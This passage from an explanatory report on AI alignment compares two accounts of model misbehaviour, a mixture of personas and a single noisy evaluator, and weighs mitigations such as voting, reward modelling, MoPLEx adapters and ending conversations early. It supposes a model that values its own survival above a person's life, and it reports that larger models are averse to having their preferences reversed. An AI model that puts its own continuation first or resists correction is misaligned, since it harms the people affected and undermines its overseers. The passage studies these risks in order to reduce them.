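Harmful training may also add noise. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had four models answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 personas, ten times per question. They measured consistency as the inverse of the spread of a persona's repeated answers. Training on insecure code reduced consistency by 75% on average, equivalent to a fourfold increase in the spread. Training on secure code reduced it by 60%, so most of the loss came from the extra training rather than its harmful content. Developers who train a model to correct its values could therefore unintentionally make each persona noisier, and they should measure consistency before and after training.

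### Rewarding coherence

Rewarding a model directly for coherence would not favor good preferences over bad ones, because a reward for avoiding preference cycles would be the same for all six rankings of three outcomes, including the worst ranking.

If a single evaluator has bad utilities, reducing its noise makes it act on them more reliably. Suppose a model values its own survival slightly above a person's life, with mean utilities that differ by 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.5. It picks its own survival in 56% of trials. If training cuts the standard deviations to 0.05 without changing the means, it does so in 92%.

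With a mixture, the effect depends on which persona is already ahead. Suppose a good persona and a harmful one always disagree, and the harmful one has weight w. Two answers to the same question from separate conversations then match with probability

w² + (1 − w)².

The chance that two answers match is lowest when a persona's weight, w, is one half, so rewarding matches pushes w towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. A harmful persona with a weight of 1% would become rarer, but one with a weight of 60% would take over. So the same reward could remove a bad persona under ordinary prompts and strengthen it in contexts where it is already common. Irpan and colleagues recognise that their method could make a model consistently unsafe. To avoid this in their jailbreak experiments, they trained only on requests that the model had refused when asked without a jailbreak.

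Entrenched values might also be harder to correct later. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which one of the model's preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers note that this doesn't show that current models resist retraining, and the models were only answering questions about hypothetical futures.

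Developers can also make answers more consistent by majority voting, which means asking a question several times and keeping the most common answer or training the model to give it. This nearly eliminates a noisy evaluator's cycles. But with the three equally likely personas whose pooled preferences form a cycle, 11 votes per question produce the answer favored by most personas in 88% of cases, and the rate of cycles rises from 33% to 68%. With more votes, the rate of cycles approaches 100%, and a model trained on the results would learn the cycle as if it were correct.

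### When the raters disagree

Developers may also put a mixture into a model by training it on the judgments of people who disagree. Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters rank three replies as the three personas did, so that the raters' pooled choices also form a cycle. If developers train a model to reproduce those choices, as in the citizens' assembly experiment, they train it to have cyclic preferences.

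Many developers instead fit a single reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model is a network that gives each reply a score, so its ranking of replies can't form a cycle. For these three groups, the best fit gives all three replies the same score, even though every rater had a clear preference.

Pooled ratings also lose the links between a person's answers. In the citizens' assembly experiment, the researchers sampled new citizens for each question, and the model learned only the proportions. Nothing in that data would teach it to answer two questions as the same citizen. It could match the assembly's proportions on every question and still combine opinions that no single citizen would hold.

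MoPLEx, a training method from Li and colleagues, is meant to keep groups of raters apart by fitting a separate adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each group. It estimates the groups and trains the adapters by expectation–maximisation, as in latent class analysis. Because short rankings may not identify the groups, the base model first writes extra replies, and the method adds them to the bottom of each ranking. A check with other ranking models supported this shortcut, as more than 81% of the extra replies scored below the existing ones.

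Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. One dataset ranked four replies to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions, and they kept only prompts where these criteria disagreed. MoPLEx matched 70.9% of the rankings to the right criterion, while mixtures of Bradley–Terry models matched about 27%, little better than guessing. MoPLEx's adapters ordered pairs of replies correctly 75.0% of the time. A version with the same extra replies but only one adapter scored 65.5%, so separating the groups accounts for much of the improvement.

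In the second dataset, the raters were 12 simulated people who differed in age, sex and race. MoPLEx identified the right rater 57.1% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the Bradley–Terry mixtures. The researchers warn that groups inferred this way might reflect spurious links between preferences and demographics. Developers also have to set the number of groups in advance.

MoPLEx doesn't specify which adapter should answer a given user. The advantage of separate adapters is that developers could choose one for a stated reason and keep it for the whole conversation. If they picked one at random for each reply, they would recreate the mixture, with known weights.

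### What developers can do without knowing which account is right

Some measures are worth taking on either account. Removing harmful examples from the training data improves a single evaluator's utilities, and in a mixture of personas it stops those examples from making a malicious persona more likely. Testing a model with prompts that resemble its training data can reveal bad behaviour that depends on context, whether the context changes the persona or the evaluator's valuation. Developers should also correct a model's choices before they train it to be consistent.

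Some other measures work only if errors are independent, and others only if errors persist. The table gives the expected number of harmful choices out of 20 for the earlier model, which chooses harmfully 0.9% of the time.

| Measure | Independent errors | Persistent persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| End the conversation at the first harmful choice | 0.165 | 0.010 |
| Ask three times in the same conversation and take the majority | 0.005 | 0.194 |
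| Ask in three new conversations and take the majority | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Ending the conversation prevents about 94% of the persona's harmful choices but only 8% of the evaluator's. Voting within a conversation nearly eliminates the evaluator's errors but makes the persona slightly worse, because its rare good choices are outvoted. Voting across new conversations works in both cases, but it is hard to use in a long task because the model needs the earlier text to continue. Copying that text into each new conversation would also copy the evidence about the persona.

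Activation capping, which keeps a model's activations near those of the Assistant, should help if harmful choices come from other personas. It would help little if the Assistant itself had bad values or made noisy judgments.

Developers can tell which column of the table applies by counting the harmful choices in each conversation. In 10,000 conversations of 20 choices, independent errors would produce about 1,650 conversations with a harmful choice, about 140 of them with more than one. A persistent persona would produce about 100 such conversations, nearly all with ten or more harmful choices. A single evaluator could produce similar clusters if it read its own first harmful choice and repeated it. Ending the conversation early would work in that case too, so developers can make this decision once they know whether errors persist, even if they can't tell whether a persona causes them.
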